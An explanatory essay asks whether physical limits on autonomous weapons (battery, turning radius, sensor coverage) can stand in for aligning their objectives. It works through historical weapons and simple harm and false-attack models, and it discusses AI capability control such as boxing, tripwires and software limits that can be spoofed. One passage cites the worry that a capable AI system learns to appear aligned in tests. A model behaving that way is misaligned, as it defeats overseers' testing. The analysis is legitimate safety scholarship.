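# Physical capability limits as a substitute for goal alignment in autonomous weapons

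## What a target-seeking weapon is, and what the claim about physical limits says

An autonomous weapon, once activated, identifies, selects and engages a target without human intervention. Such weapons predate the debate about them. In March 1943, German submarines first went to sea with the T4 Falke, a torpedo that steered itself towards the noise of ships. By then the United States also had an acoustic torpedo. Newer examples include loitering munitions, which circle over an area until their sensors detect a target and then dive on it.

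Because nobody approves each individual attack, the people who design, buy or regulate these weapons need some other reason to be confident about what they will hit. One approach is to try to make the weapon's goal match what the commander intends and the law permits. Another is to limit what the weapon can physically do. A weapon with a small battery, a wide turning circle, a short-range sensor and no radio link has few ways to do damage, whatever its software is doing. Much of the appeal of this second approach is that engineers can weigh a battery and measure a turning circle far more easily than they can inspect a trained neural network. In its strongest form, the approach holds that tight enough physical limits would make the weapon safe regardless of its goal, so aligning the goal would be unnecessary.

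### The parts of a homing weapon

*Missile Control and Guidance Systems*, a chapter of the US Navy manual *Naval Ordnance and Gunnery*, describes a guided missile as consisting mainly of an airframe, propulsion, a warhead, a fuze and guidance equipment. The chapter covers eight kinds of guidance. With pre-set guidance, the crew fixes the path before launch, while with command guidance, the missile receives instructions from outside during flight. With homing guidance, a sensor on board supplies the target data. Palumbo (2010), in *Guest Editor's Introduction*, says that homing is more accurate than any other form of missile guidance because these data keep improving as the missile approaches its target.

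An attack starts with the sensor, which may be a hydrophone, a radar receiver, an infrared detector or a camera. The weapon's electronics compare the sensor's readings with a target profile, the pattern of readings that the weapon treats as a target. Something harmless can also match the profile, which leads to a false attack. When the readings match, the guidance turns the target's direction into steering commands. The fuze sets off the warhead on contact or at close range.

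For missiles the standard steering rule is proportional navigation, which Palumbo, Blauwkamp and Lloyd (2010), in *Basic Principles of Homing Guidance*, describe as reliable and robust over some fifty years of use. In its simplest form the rule is

a = N × V × ω

where a is the sideways acceleration that the guidance commands, V is the speed at which missile and target approach each other, ω is the rate at which the line of sight from missile to target is turning, and N is a constant, usually between 3 and 5. If the line of sight holds still while the distance shrinks, the two are on a collision course and the rule commands no turn. If they approach at 600 metres per second, the line turns at 0.01 radians per second and N is 4, the command is 24 metres per second squared, about two and a half times the acceleration of gravity. The rule commands only sideways acceleration, and for a practical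 reason: as Palumbo and his co-authors note, guided missiles typically have no direct control over acceleration along their own length. The software can ask for a turn but not for more speed.

The American torpedo of the Second World War had all of these parts in simple form. The Navy called it the Mark 24 mine to conceal what it could do. An aircraft dropped it near a submarine, and it ran in a preset circle, listening, until it picked up a noise to steer by. It carried 92 pounds of explosive with a contact fuze. Its battery drove it at up to 12 knots for about ten minutes of searching, so it could travel only about two nautical miles, or roughly 4,000 yards, however its circuits steered it.

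### What a weapon's objective is

A target-seeking weapon's objective is whatever its software (in 1943, its circuits) acts to bring about, and the word implies nothing about a mind. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) developed a similar notion of purpose, with a target-seeking torpedo as its example. The paper grew out of wartime work by Wiener and Bigelow on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it. The device was not a success, as *The Birth of Cybernetics* recounts, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as closing the gap between a current state and an intended one.

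In their 1943 paper, Rosenblueth and his co-authors call behaviour purposeful if it may be interpreted as directed to a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation in space or time to something else. A clock is not purposeful by this definition, because its orderly movement has no final condition. A gun is not purposeful either, because a soldier may use it for a purpose or fire it at random, and its mechanism favours neither. They call a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism "intrinsically purposeful". Unlike the clock and the gun, it uses negative feedback, in which signals from the goal correct its course by the margin of its error. They admit that "may be interpreted" is vague, but keep the concept because it is useful.

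If a weapon's purpose sits in its feedback loop, that purpose can differ from the purpose of whoever launched it, though the paper does not draw this consequence. A torpedo that homes on the loudest propeller will do so even when that propeller belongs to a friendly ship. The paper also contains an early remark about capability limits, that the sensors of a machine or an animal restrict which purposes it can pursue and how well. A bloodhound, for example, can follow a trail but cannot head off its quarry, because scent gives it too little information about where the quarry is going.

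The torpedo's objective is a fixed rule, close to "steer towards the strongest sound", which an engineer can read off the circuit diagram. Other weapons may carry a learned policy. A policy is a rule that assigns a command to every possible history of sensor readings. Training produces a learned policy by adjusting a large set of numbers until the system scores well on examples or in simulation. The designers choose the score but don't write the rule, so they have to infer the objective from how the system behaves. A weapon can also combine learned and fixed rules, with a trained recogniser to pick the target and proportional navigation to reach it.

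### Three things that goal alignment could mean

Goal alignment means that the weapon's objective matches what its commander intends and what the law permits, including in situations nobody foresaw. Those are two standards, and machine learning adds a third.

A soldier would most naturally take goal alignment to mean obedience to the commander's intent. An obedient weapon can still break the law, because it would carry out an unlawful attack if its commander intended one. Compliance with the law of war is a separate standard, which requires, among other things, that the target be military and that the expected harm to civilians not be excessive. Machine learning researchers often use the term more narrowly, to mean that a system has learned the objective its training was meant to teach. If every tank in the training images stood on sand, the system may learn to respond to sand instead of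 tanks, and its designers may not find out until it ignores a tank on grass or attacks a bus on sand.

A single attack can meet one of these standards and fail another. Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, describes the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition that detects radar signals, checks them against a database of friendly ones and dives on any radar not listed. It cannot tell whether the radar belongs to an anti-aircraft station or is on the roof of a school. If it struck the school, it would have done what its designers built it to do, so there would be no failure of learning. But the commander, who wanted air defences destroyed, would not have wanted this, and the attack might well be unlawful. If the claim about physical limits is right, those limits solve all three problems, and nobody has to decide which of them counts as alignment.

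### Building the restraint into the weapon

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the clearest proposal for building lawful restraint into the weapon itself, which he calls an "ethical governor." This software component sits between the part of a robot that proposes actions and the part that carries them out. It checks every proposed use of lethal force and blocks any that is impermissible.

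The program works through a fixed order of checks. First, the target must be identified with enough certainty. Second, the proposed attack must not violate any active prohibition; these encode the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement. Third, at least one rule must require the attack, not just permit it. Finally, the program searches the available weapons and release points for a combination that is likely to destroy the target with the least harm to civilians and damage to buildings. If every combination would do too much harm or damage relative to the target's importance, the program blocks the attack.

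Arkin and two colleagues tested a prototype on a simulated unmanned aircraft. In one scenario, the aircraft detected enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. The controller proposed an attack, and the governor suppressed it under a rule against attacks near cultural landmarks. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor selected a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

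Sharkey's main objection is that the governor evaluates only the descriptions it receives. It has no sensors of its own, and he says it relies on information from systems "yet 'to be developed'" by others. The cemetery test worked because the simulation supplied the facts that these were enemy soldiers and that this was a cemetery. Arkin's team acknowledged this and called accurate target discrimination a major assumption of the research. The program is named after James Watt's steam-engine governor, which responds directly to the speed of a turning shaft, whereas no instrument responds directly to civilian status. Sharkey adds that the law has no definition of a civilian that a programmer could translate into code. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines civilians as people who are not combatants.

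He also separates an easy problem of proportionality from a hard one. The easy problem is choosing the bomb that kills fifty schoolchildren instead of two hundred, and software can help with it. The hard problem is deciding whether the military gain justifies any attack near the school. The prototype did not attempt the hard problem. The researchers assigned each target's importance on a scale from one to five before the program ran. Image recognition has improved enormously since 2012, which weakens the part of the objection about sensors but does not help with the hard problem.

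### Limiting what a system can do

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the alternative its best-known formulation in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which is about hypothetical AI systems far more capable than people. He divides methods of controlling such systems into motivation selection, which shapes a system's goals, and capability control, which limits what it can do. John Danaher's summary, *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014), says the aim of capability control is that the system should pose no threat "whatever its motivations might be", which is very close to the claim about weapons.

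Several of Bostrom's capability control methods have rough counterparts in a weapon. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, lists among others boxing (minimizing the system's contact with the world), stunting (restricting its abilities or information) and tripwires (shutting it down if it crosses some boundary). A missile without a radio link is partly boxed, and a torpedo with a ten-minute battery is stunted. According to the guide, capability control probably doesn't solve much, because boxing or stunting a superintelligence mostly postpones the problem of using it safely. This objection applies poorly to weapons, because nobody needs a torpedo to do more than its narrow job. But Bostrom also thought it hard to stunt a system enough to make it safe while leaving it useful, and that difficulty does apply to weapons, since one too limited to destroy anything is useless.

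Similar thinking appears in current work on AI safety. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) observes that risk generally rises with a system's autonomy, its generality and its intelligence within a domain, and recommends limiting one or more of them. It gives a robotic lawn mower as an example of a system with high autonomy but little generality or intelligence. A homing torpedo also fits that description, but the scheme does not account for the 92 pounds of explosive it carries.

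Whether this works depends on the kind of limit a designer uses. A hard limit, such as the energy in a battery, comes from physics or from separate hardware, and the weapon's guidance software cannot change it. A soft limit holds only while software, navigation data or a radio link works as intended. A boundary on a digital map is soft because a false position signal can carry the weapon across it. Arkin's governor is also soft. *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (2018), the report of a NATO workshop, contains an early proposal for a hard limit, which involves keeping the lethal equipment physically separate so that even a rogue software agent cannot reach it. That could work for an agent that guards a vehicle's computer network and does not need the gun, but it cannot fully work for a homing weapon, whose guidance has to steer the warhead to a target.

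### The argument and the worst-case test

A weapon's capability envelope is the set of outcomes it can physically bring about, whatever its software commands. With that term, the strong claim about physical limits becomes a short argument:

1. A weapon can do only what its envelope allows.
2. The envelope holds whatever the software does.
3. Every outcome inside the envelope is acceptable.

Therefore the weapon's objective does not matter to its safety.

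Premise 1 is true by definition. Premise 2 is an engineering claim, and it is true only if hard limits set the envelope. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) argues for relying on such limits in general, because a capable system may learn to appear aligned in tests, whereas constraints in its environment "do not depend on the system's internal state". But the paper counts permission controls among those constraints, and these are commonly enforced by software. Its military example, physical isolation with strict access control, keeps people and programs away from a weapon but does not limit one already in flight.

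A worst-case test makes premise 3 precise. It asks how much harm the weapon could do inside its envelope if its objective were as bad as possible. Write E for the envelope, π for a policy, Π(E) for all the policies that the weapon could carry out inside E, and H(π) for the harm that follows from π. Then

H*(E) = the maximum of H(π) over all π in Π(E)

and premise 3 says that H*(E) < h, where h is the most harm that whoever answers for the weapon will accept. The conclusion follows at once. No policy can do more harm than the worst one, so if the worst one stays below h, every policy does, including whichever one the weapon really has. Objectives may still differ in how much harm they do below the threshold, and they certainly differ in whether the weapon hits what it is for. "Does not matter" means only that no objective can make the weapon unacceptable.

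The result of the test depends on where the weapon is launched. If a Mark 24 torpedo is launched beside an enemy submarine in mid-ocean, with no other vessel within reach, the worst available policy can do little except sink the submarine or miss it. If the same torpedo is launched beside a convoy, the worst policy steers it into a troopship. E and H*(E) therefore belong to a particular launch, not to a model of weapon. A policy also has only the sensor's readings to go on, so a torpedo that cannot distinguish a troopship from a freighter by sound cannot seek out troopships, though it may hit one by chance. Anyone who uses the test therefore has to say whether H means harm averaged over all the places where ships might be, or harm when the ships are in the worst possible places.

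Both H and h require a further choice. H counts only the harm that the weapon does, so it misses the harm when a ship's gun ignores an incoming missile and the crew may die. For a defensive weapon, the test has to count failures to act, or the conclusion covers less than it seems to. The limit h cannot be zero. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives, as a model argument, that an AI system is not capable of serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used", but nobody can make that argument for a working weapon. Someone, whether a commander or the lawyers who examine new weapons for the state, has to decide how much harm is acceptable, and to whom. Harm may also not be all that counts. Robert Sparrow, in *Robots and Respect*, holds that the ethical case for autonomous targeting in restricted domains is stronger than critics have typically acknowledged,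 but still defends the intuition that something about it is ethically problematic. If he is right, a weapon could pass the worst-case test and remain objectionable.

A weaker claim, which needs only the first two premises, is that physical limits cap the harm from any error at H*(E). It leaves open whether that cap is low enough, and it is compatible with much further work on the weapon's objective. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this weaker kind of claim about AI systems in general. It recommends limits on autonomy and access because they constrain particular routes to harm, but adds that they do not resolve every pathway, since a malicious user can do damage with a system that has hardly any autonomy. Even the weaker claim is easy to overstate. Shrinking the envelope can never raise H*(E), but it lowers H*(E) only if it removes the worst outcomes. For example, if the worst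 outcome is a torpedo hitting a troopship 500 yards away, halving the battery does not lower H*(E), because the torpedo can still reach the ship.

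## Fuel, speed and steering: where a weapon can go

Distance is the easiest part of a capability envelope to calculate. A weapon's endurance is the energy it carries divided by the power it uses, and its range is its speed multiplied by its endurance:

D = v × t, where t = usable energy / power

A small drone with a 100 watt-hour battery and motors that draw 300 watts can fly for 20 minutes, or 18 kilometres at 15 metres per second. If it doesn't have to come back, it could reach anywhere within 18 kilometres of its launch point, an area of about 1,000 square kilometres, roughly the land area of Hong Kong. A loitering munition that flies for 6 hours at 50 metres per second covers 1,080 kilometres and could reach anywhere in an area of about 3.7 million square kilometres, larger than India. Its range is 60 times greater, but its reachable area is 3,600 times greater because the area of a circle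 grows with the square of its radius. Both flight times are realistic. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* gives about 15 minutes for the American Switchblade and up to six hours for the Israeli Harop.

Cutting fuel is an effective way to limit where a weapon can go. Half the fuel gives roughly half the range, and so about a quarter of the reachable area. A launch crew can load less fuel without changing the design, as long as it leaves enough for headwinds and for finding the target.

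The circle is only a first approximation, because wind and height can both extend a drone's reach. A battery limits how far a drone travels through the air, so if the air is moving, the circle moves with it. In a steady wind of 10 metres per second, the small drone's circle shifts 12 kilometres downwind during the flight, and its farthest point is then 30 kilometres from the launcher. A planner who doesn't know the wind's direction in advance has to draw a circle of that radius, which has nearly three times the area of the original. Height also stores energy. A winged drone that runs out of fuel at 3,000 metres can glide another 30 kilometres if it travels ten metres forward for every metre it drops.

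Steering is the other half of the calculation. Anything that moves at speed v around a circle of radius R accelerates sideways at v²/R. If a is the greatest sideways acceleration that the weapon's wings, fins or rudders can produce, its tightest turn has the radius

R = v²/a

A weapon flying at 50 metres per second with a maximum sideways acceleration of 10 metres per second squared, about one g, has a minimum turning radius of 250 metres. A missile flying at 600 metres per second with ten times that acceleration has a minimum turning radius of 3.6 kilometres.

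A wide turning circle protects bystanders mainly when the weapon is also short of energy. At any moment there is a circle of radius R on either side of the weapon that it cannot turn into directly, but people inside those circles are not necessarily safe. The loitering munition can fly past, circle back in about half a minute and try again, and it has six hours of flight to do so. The missile's full circle is more than 22 kilometres long. Its rocket motor may burn for only a few seconds, and after that every hard turn slows it down and it can't regain the speed. The region it can reach is therefore more like a lobe stretching ahead of the launcher than a circle around it.

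### Ground the sensor actually sweeps

No weapon looks at everything it could reach. If its sensor covers a strip of width w, and the strips don't overlap, the searched area is

S = w × D

If its sensor covers a strip two kilometres wide, the six-hour munition searches 2,160 square kilometres, or 0.06 per cent of the area it can reach. The small drone with the same sensor would search 36 square kilometres, about 3.5 per cent of its reachable area. Searched area grows in proportion to range, while reachable area grows with the square of range, so a weapon with a longer range searches a smaller share of the area it can reach.

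Whether the searched area or the reachable area matters depends on what has gone wrong. If the objective is sound but the sensor sometimes mistakes a bus for a tank, the weapon can attack only the buses it comes across. The expected number of false attacks then depends on the size of the searched area, the density of buses and how often the sensor mistakes them for tanks. But if a crew member enters the wrong coordinates, or the weapon's policy is as bad as it could be, the weapon may fly straight to any point it has the fuel to reach. The worst-case test therefore has to use the reachable area for any weapon that can navigate to a place without first sensing something there.

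The size of the area a weapon searches also understates how many moving objects it can detect. A munition that circles over a crossroads for two hours covers very little ground, but its sensor may detect every vehicle that passes through.

### HARM and Harpy

The American HARM missile and the Israeli Harpy, the loitering munition in Sharkey's example of a radar on a school roof, both home in on radar signals. The HARM flies for about four and a half minutes and the Harpy for more than two and a half hours, according to Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Center for a New American Security, 2016). Brookings puts their ranges at about 55 miles and more than 300 miles. The Harpy is therefore about six times slower, but it can stay in the air more than thirty times longer and reach targets across about thirty times the area.

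Scharre asks what would happen if both weapons had the same seeker and targeting algorithm, and the algorithm began to mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars. A HARM would hit one only if it lay in the seeker's field of view during the short time the seeker was active. A Harpy would have hours to search a wide area for one. Since the software and its fault are identical, the difference in risk comes entirely from the envelope. This thought experiment doesn't rest on accident records, but the reasoning seems sound, and it supports the weaker claim that physical limits cap the harm from an error.

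It gives less support to the strong claim, because some of the HARM's safety comes from the person who fires it. The missile's flight is so short that it is useful only when aimed at a known or likely radar, so the crew can consider whether that radar stands among houses. A Harpy's crew can only judge the likely harm from attacking radars across a wide area. The short flight does not prevent a HARM from hitting the wrong radar if the crew fires at one.

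Ammunition limits both weapons too. Each destroys itself in its attack, so one faulty Harpy can hit at most one wrong target. Scharre contrasts the Harpy with a hypothetical radar-hunting drone that carries several missiles, stays up for 8 to 24 hours and returns to base. If its targeting failed, it could keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out of missiles. He uses "damage potential" to mean the harm a weapon could do before anyone can correct it. This depends on how the weapon is armed, what kind of target it attacks, how long correction takes, how fast it attacks, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can reach. A heavily loaded intercontinental bomber has far more damage potential than a quadcopter with a pistol.

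### The anti-ship Tomahawk

Long reach can also make a weapon less useful to the side that owns it. *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk* describes the US Navy's anti-ship Tomahawk as a cruise missile with a range of about 450 kilometres and a radar seeker very similar to that of the shorter-range Harpoon. At roughly 880 kilometres per hour, it took about half an hour to fly that far. A warship at 30 knots covers 28 kilometres in that time, and the launching crew cannot know in which direction, so the target could be anywhere in a circle of about 2,500 square kilometres when the missile arrived. If the sighting was half an hour old at launch, the circle grew to about 10,000 square kilometres. The missile then had to search, and the first ship its radar found might be a tanker or a fishing boat.

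A missile that flies a quarter of the distance at the same speed has a sixteenth of the area of uncertainty, around 160 square kilometres if the sighting is fresh. The shorter-range missile is no better at recognising ships, but there is much less sea where it could encounter the wrong one.

The Navy withdrew the anti-ship version in 1994 and converted the missiles for attacks on land, according to Seaforces Online's *RGM-109 Tomahawk UGM TLAM*. The usual explanation is partly this targeting problem and partly the end of the Cold War, which removed the Soviet fleet the missile was meant to attack. It is hard to say how much each mattered. Concern about hitting neutral ships or about wasting expensive missiles would have led to the same decision, so the withdrawal is weak evidence that the Navy thought the missile too dangerous.

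The Navy has since changed its mind about the range. It planned to start putting a new anti-ship Tomahawk on destroyers by late September 2025, Taipei Times (2025) reported. Admiral Daryl Caudle welcomed the missile, saying "the more fungible you make a weapon, the more utility it has". That reasoning works against tight physical limits on weapons. According to the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, the missile builds on a wider modernisation of the Tomahawk that includes better communications. If a crew can send a moving ship's latest position to the missile in flight, the circle of uncertainty shrinks again, but only while the radio link works. This would address the old missile's problem through communications rather than a physical limit, leaving the reachable area as large as before.

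### One-way attack drones

The cheap drones that fly long distances and crash into their targets are slow, but they can stay in the air for hours. The American one is LUCAS (Low-cost Unmanned Combat Attack System), which the company SpektreWorks reverse-engineered from the Iranian Shahed-136. US forces first used it in combat in the strikes on Iran of 28 February 2026, according to Military Times' *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Plans to Mass Produce Attack Drone Used in Iran War* (2026) reported that by mid-March the Pentagon was planning to mass-produce it.

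SpektreWorks hasn't published detailed specifications for LUCAS. The closest available are for its FLM 136, a target drone of the same shape. In *SpektreWorks LUCAS*, Parsch (2025) thinks LUCAS is most likely an armed version of the FLM 136, for which he lists an endurance of 6 hours, a range of more than 650 kilometres and a cruising speed of 137 kilometres per hour. The company fact sheet that FlightGlobal cites gives the same endurance and nearly the same range, but a cruising speed of only 101 kilometres per hour. In six hours, the drone would fly 606 kilometres at the lower speed or 822 at the higher, which gives a reachable area of 1.2 or 2.1 million square kilometres. A worst-case test should use the larger area until someone measures the aircraft's performance.

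The table compares these weapons by area. Each area is a full circle with the stated distance as its radius. This overstates the area for the HARM, which cannot turn round and fly that far backwards.

| Weapon | Time under way | Distance | Area of circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark 24 torpedo | 10 minutes | 3.7 km | 43 km² |
| Small drone (worked case) | 20 minutes | 18 km | 1,000 km² |
| HARM | 4.5 minutes | 89 km | 25,000 km² |
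| Harpy | 2.5 hours | 480 km | 730,000 km² |
| LUCAS (listed range of FLM 136) | 6 hours | 650 km | 1.3 million km² |
| Loitering munition (worked case) | 6 hours | 1,080 km | 3.7 million km² |

LUCAS may not strictly be an autonomous weapon. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, describes it as navigating autonomously towards a target and detonating on impact, which would also fit a drone whose target a person chose before launch. A drone that only flies to coordinates doesn't search for targets, but it can reach as large an area as if it did, and a wrong coordinate could send it anywhere in that area. A geofence, a boundary on a digital map, might keep it within a smaller region, but only as a soft limit.

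### How test ranges calculate a danger zone

Test ranges face a practical version of this problem before every live firing. They calculate a weapon danger zone, the area that a malfunctioning weapon or pieces of it could hit. Analysts start with the planned launch height, speed, heading and aim point. They list the ways the weapon can fail, such as the motor burning out early, a fin jamming at full deflection or the seeker losing the target. Then they simulate many flights, with failures at random moments and in varying winds, and record where the weapon lands. They add the distance that fragments and ricochets travel, and draw a boundary that contains all but a very small fraction of the impacts. Range staff keep people outside that boundary.

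This works well for a bomb that glides a few kilometres. Few ranges are big enough to contain everywhere a cruise missile could reach, so test missiles commonly carry a flight termination system, a separate receiver that lets a safety officer end the flight. Suppose a missile is flying at 250 metres per second, 1,000 metres up, and the officer takes 10 seconds to notice a fault and act. The missile covers 2.5 kilometres before the command arrives. It then falls for about 14 seconds and, ignoring air resistance, travels up to another 3.6 kilometres. The missile could therefore land up to about six kilometres from its planned track, rather than hundreds. In war, most missiles fly without such a receiver, partly because an enemy might learn to send the termination signal.

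A danger zone can be much smaller than the reachable area because it takes account of probability. A jammed fin usually sends a missile into a spiral or into the ground, and almost never on a smooth 400-kilometre flight to a particular hospital, so analysts can leave the hospital outside the boundary. A missile with the wrong objective could make that flight with every part working. Even a good calculation of the danger from broken hardware is therefore little guide to the danger from a bad objective. A working missile can also fly beyond a cleared area, as in 2001, when one from a Ukrainian exercise flew past its practice target and destroyed an airliner, Siberia Airlines Flight 1812.

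### USS Tang and the launcher's own safety

The people who launch a weapon start out within its reach, whatever its range. The American submarine USS Tang was attacking a Japanese convoy in the Formosa Strait on the night of 24 October 1944 when one of its own torpedoes sank it. According to the U.S. Navy's war damage report, *U.S.S. Tang (SS-306)*, the crew had spent about an hour checking the last two torpedoes, partly withdrawing them from their tubes, inspecting the gyroscopes and confirming that the steering moved freely. They also pointed the submarine at the target so that the torpedoes needed only to run straight ahead.

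The first of the two torpedoes ran straight, but the second turned sharply left as soon as it left the tube. USS Tang went to emergency speed and tried to swing clear, but the torpedo, carrying 570 pounds of explosive, struck the submarine's stern about twenty seconds after firing. Nine men survived. The same thing probably happened to USS Tullibee in March 1944. The Navy had known for some time that its torpedoes could do this. Cox (2017), in *Torpedo Versus Torpedo*, writes that the Navy never completely stopped its older Mark 14 from running in circles, although Tang's torpedo was a newer Mark 18.

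Tang's torpedo had no seeker and chose no target. Its objective, if the word applies, was to hold a straight course, as the crew wanted, but the steering failed. Even perfect goal alignment would have made no difference. The torpedo's physical limits did not help either. At its rated 29 knots, it covered about 300 metres in twenty seconds, enough to complete a circle with a radius of just under 50 metres, ignoring the submarine's own movement. The warhead armed after about 200 yards, so it was live when the torpedo came back. A torpedo that could turn more tightly, with a radius of about 30 metres, would have returned before it was armed and probably done little damage.

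The U.S. Navy report adds that the Bureau of Ordnance was developing an anti-circular-run device. Such a device typically monitors how far the torpedo has turned from its launch course and, if it turns too far, stops it or keeps the warhead from firing. This is a hard limit only if the device senses direction independently of the steering. If both rely on the same gyroscope, drift in that gyroscope can make both fail. Homing torpedoes are harder to limit this way because they must be free to turn after their targets. Some wartime homing torpedoes ran straight to the neighbourhood of the target before beginning their search, as the Naval Submarine League's *WWII Development of Homing Torpedoes 1940-1946* recounts, and some of these also had anti-circular-run devices. The specification for the post-war Mark 35 torpedo included one because of the wartime accidents, according to NavWeaps.

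Designers also limited depth. The Mark 24 stopped homing and returned to its depth control if it rose above about 40 feet, so that it would pass beneath surface ships. A troopship close to the launch point would be safe from it while that ceiling held. But the ceiling was a soft limit because it was part of the same control system that steered the torpedo up and down. As a further precaution, Allied commanders had their aircraft drop no homing torpedoes when working with surface ships against submarines. Even so, the Naval Submarine League records that one chased HMS Biter.

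### The drone that reached Zagreb

On the night of 10 March 2022, a Soviet-made Tu-141 reconnaissance drone, 14 metres long and weighing about six tonnes, crashed in Zagreb, Croatia. It had taken off from Ukrainian territory and crossed Romania and Hungary, according to the Croatian government's *This kind of incident cannot happen again, closer cooperation is needed*. RFE/RL reported that it spent almost an hour in the airspace of three NATO countries and that none of them responded. According to early findings in The Aviationist's *Tu-141 drone may have crashed in Croatia after flying undetected* (2022), it had lost its control signal and flown on until it ran out of fuel.

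Investigators later found that the drone had been carrying a bomb, which exploded on impact. It came down next to a residence for 4,500 students. Nobody was hurt, but the explosion damaged nearly 100 parked vehicles according to SpaceWar, or about 40 according to TribLive.

The fuel limit worked in this case. The drone's published range is 1,000 kilometres, and Jennings (2022), writing for the defence publisher Janes, noted that this was enough to reach Zagreb from western Ukraine but not from Russia. The limit therefore helped narrow down where the drone had come from, although investigators could not conclusively say which side had launched it. But the limit did not ensure that the drone would come down somewhere safe. With less fuel, it would have come down sooner, in a field or in another town.

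## Sensing: what a weapon can find and what it confuses

Fuel and steering determine where a weapon can go, but a homing weapon also needs something to home on. Its target profile determines what it then attacks. *Target profiles* (2020), a paper by the British weapons-policy non-profit Article 36, illustrates the idea with landmines. A typical anti-personnel mine goes off under a weight of more than 10 kilograms, and an anti-vehicle mine under more than 150 kilograms. These profiles were designed to match soldiers and military vehicles, but a sheep also fits the first and a school bus the second.

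### What each sensor misses

An anti-radar weapon carries a receiver that measures the frequency, length and spacing of incoming radar pulses and compares the pattern with a stored library. It cannot detect a radar that is switched off or anything that never transmits, which includes people and most buildings. It also cannot tell who is operating a radar, which matters when both sides have bought the same model. Which radars it attacks depends on how the designers use the library. In Sharkey's account, the Harpy attacks any radar that is not on a list of friendly ones, so it would attack an unlisted weather radar. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari 2026) instead follows the manufacturer, which says the Harpy looks for known hostile air defence radars and breaks off if the radar stops transmitting. A Harpy that works this way would ignore the weather radar.

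Anti-ship missiles more often transmit their own radar pulses and measure the echoes. An echo's delay gives the distance to the object, and its strength roughly indicates the object's size, although shape matters too. A few metal plates joined at right angles can return as strong an echo as a ship, and navies use such reflectors as decoys. A simple seeker detects both a warship and a container ship as large echoes on a flat sea, which partly explains why Argentine missiles hit the Atlantic Conveyor in 1982.

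Infrared detectors pick up heat, so a running engine stands out clearly, but a tank that has stood in a field overnight may not. Article 36 describes a weapon that targets the heat of vehicle engines, and notes that a commander who wants to use it against armoured vehicles has to know that civilian vehicles also fit the profile. Infrared detectors are also poor at showing who is inside a vehicle. Ordinary window glass blocks the longer infrared wavelengths that bodies give off, so a full bus can look much like an empty one.

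Homing torpedoes like the Mark 24 steer by the noise of propellers and machinery. Sound bends as the water temperature changes, so a torpedo may detect a ship easily one day and miss it at the same distance the next. A drifting ship with its engines off is almost silent. Loudness is also a poor guide to military importance, since navies spend far more than shipping companies on making their ships quiet.

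A camera with a learned classifier records much more detail than any of these. The classifier is a neural network that scores the image against each class of object it was trained on, such as "tank" or "truck". If the score for a target class passes a threshold, the weapon treats the object as a target. An object that belongs to none of the classes still gets scores, so a combine harvester might be classified as a tank because that is the closest match. Fog, darkness and camouflage make errors more likely. Even a perfect classifier would recognise objects only by their appearance, so it could not detect that the men in the back of an army truck are prisoners, or that a family is now driving a pickup that a militia used last week.

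The sensor is a hard limit, because no software can make a radar receiver detect body heat. The target profile, which defines the signals the weapon treats as a target, is usually a soft limit because it is stored as data. For example, a mistake in a file of radar signals could make an airport's radar a target. The landmine is an exception, because a physical spring sets the pressure that triggers it.

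### Switching on late and looking narrowly

Designers can shrink the searched area by keeping the seeker off for most of the flight and by narrowing its field of view. Only the distance flown with the seeker on then counts, and the width of the strip is roughly

w = 2 × d × tan(θ/2)

where d is the distance at which the sensor can recognise a target and θ is the angle of its field of view. A seeker that recognises targets at one kilometre and has a field of view of 28 degrees covers a strip 500 metres wide.

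Suppose a missile flies 90 kilometres with its seeker on the whole way, scanning a strip two kilometres wide. It searches 180 square kilometres. If the seeker instead came on only for the last 3.6 kilometres and scanned a strip 500 metres wide, the missile would search 1.8 square kilometres, a hundredth as much.

The drawback is that the crew has to know where the target will be to within about 250 metres. A truck at 60 kilometres an hour covers that distance in 15 seconds, so this works best against targets that stay in place.

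Movement and software can also extend these limits. A lens has a fixed angle of view, but a seeker can sweep a wider strip if its mount swivels or the weapon weaves from side to side. Software normally controls when the seeker switches on, so a worst-case test should assume that the seeker is on from launch unless separate hardware keeps it off.

### The false-attack model

*Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis* (Jacques, 2002) gives the basic mathematics for calculating how much a smaller search area helps. Jacques, then at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, considered munitions that fly over an area, attack the first object they classify as a target and destroy themselves in the process.

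Let λ be the number of non-targets per square kilometre that the sensor might confuse with a target, p the probability that it mistakes any one of them, and A the searched area. Assume for now that the area contains no real targets. Divide it into n small patches. The chance of a false attack in any one patch is about λpA/n, so the chance of getting through all of them without one is (1 − λpA/n)ⁿ. As the patches get smaller, this approaches exp(−λpA), and so

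P(false attack) = 1 − exp(−λpA)

If there are five civilian vehicles per square kilometre and a sensor mistakes one in fifty for a target, then λ = 5 and p = 0.02. The missile that searches 1.8 square kilometres has about a 16 per cent chance of making a false attack. The six-hour loitering munition from the range calculations, this time searching a strip one kilometre wide, covers 1,080 square kilometres and is almost certain to make one. On average, its first false attack would come after it had searched ten square kilometres, which takes a little over three minutes.

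To bring the risk down to 1 per cent, the missile's sensor could make no more than about one mistake per 900 vehicles, and the loitering munition's sensor no more than one per 540,000. When a weapon searches an area that contains no target, keeping the area small can reduce the risk as much as an enormous improvement in recognition.

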